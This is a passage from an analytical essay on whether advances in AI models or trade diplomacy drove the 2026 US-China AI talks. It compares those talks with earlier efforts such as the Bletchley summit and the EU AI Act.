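The timing of the 2026 talks suggests that a new AI model helped prompt them. In April, Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Before the May summit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month and warned that AI could help criminals attack banks. Lizzi Lee, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks Mythos partly drove the push for talks. The model also gave Beijing, which was worried about its own networks, a reason to take part.

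The alarm about AI in September probably contributed less to the dialogue than the dates suggest. The governments announced the dialogue two weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. But Reuters had reported plans for the AI talks on 21 July, so his warning cannot explain why the governments planned them. It may have made the announcement more popular or helped advance the incident channel.

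Bessent said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, while Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. Each account favors the speaker's own country, and neither is good evidence of the other government's motives.

Trade diplomacy could instead explain why the two governments agreed to talk about AI. Trump and Xi were already meeting to settle disputes over tariffs, chips and rare earths, and they needed results to announce at each summit. Bessent led both the trade talks and the AI talks, and the first AI session took place as part of a trade negotiation. Talks about AI were easy to add to the announced results because neither side had to spend money or give up military strength.

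Bessent's double role is weaker evidence than it looks. Fudan University attributes it partly to the departure in March of David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, which left a gap that Bessent filled as Treasury Secretary. If negotiators had only wanted easy results, they could have focused on other topics. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls.

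The Busan summit in October 2025 helps separate the two explanations. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce there but did not restart the AI talks. They had the same trade motives as in May 2026, and many of the same negotiators. The main change in AI between the two meetings was that models had become much better at finding security flaws, and officials in both capitals had noticed. A single comparison proves little, especially since relations had also improved by May. Still, the most likely explanation is that new models led the two governments to discuss AI, while trade diplomacy determined when they met and who negotiated.

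The wider agreements fit this pattern only in part. The Bletchley Park summit took place eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and its declaration was explicitly about the most advanced models. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Council of Europe began exploring a treaty in 2019, so recent breakthroughs did not prompt it. Between 2023 and 2026, the summits came to focus less on safety, even as AI improved faster than ever.

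Advances in AI have therefore done more to start talks than to produce limits. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments moved furthest on criminals and terrorists, whom neither wants to protect, and on accidents that either side could mistake for an attack. Because the talks are closely tied to trade, they could also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. The dialogue will have no treaty, permanent staff or published timetable to keep it going if the tariff truce lapses in January.
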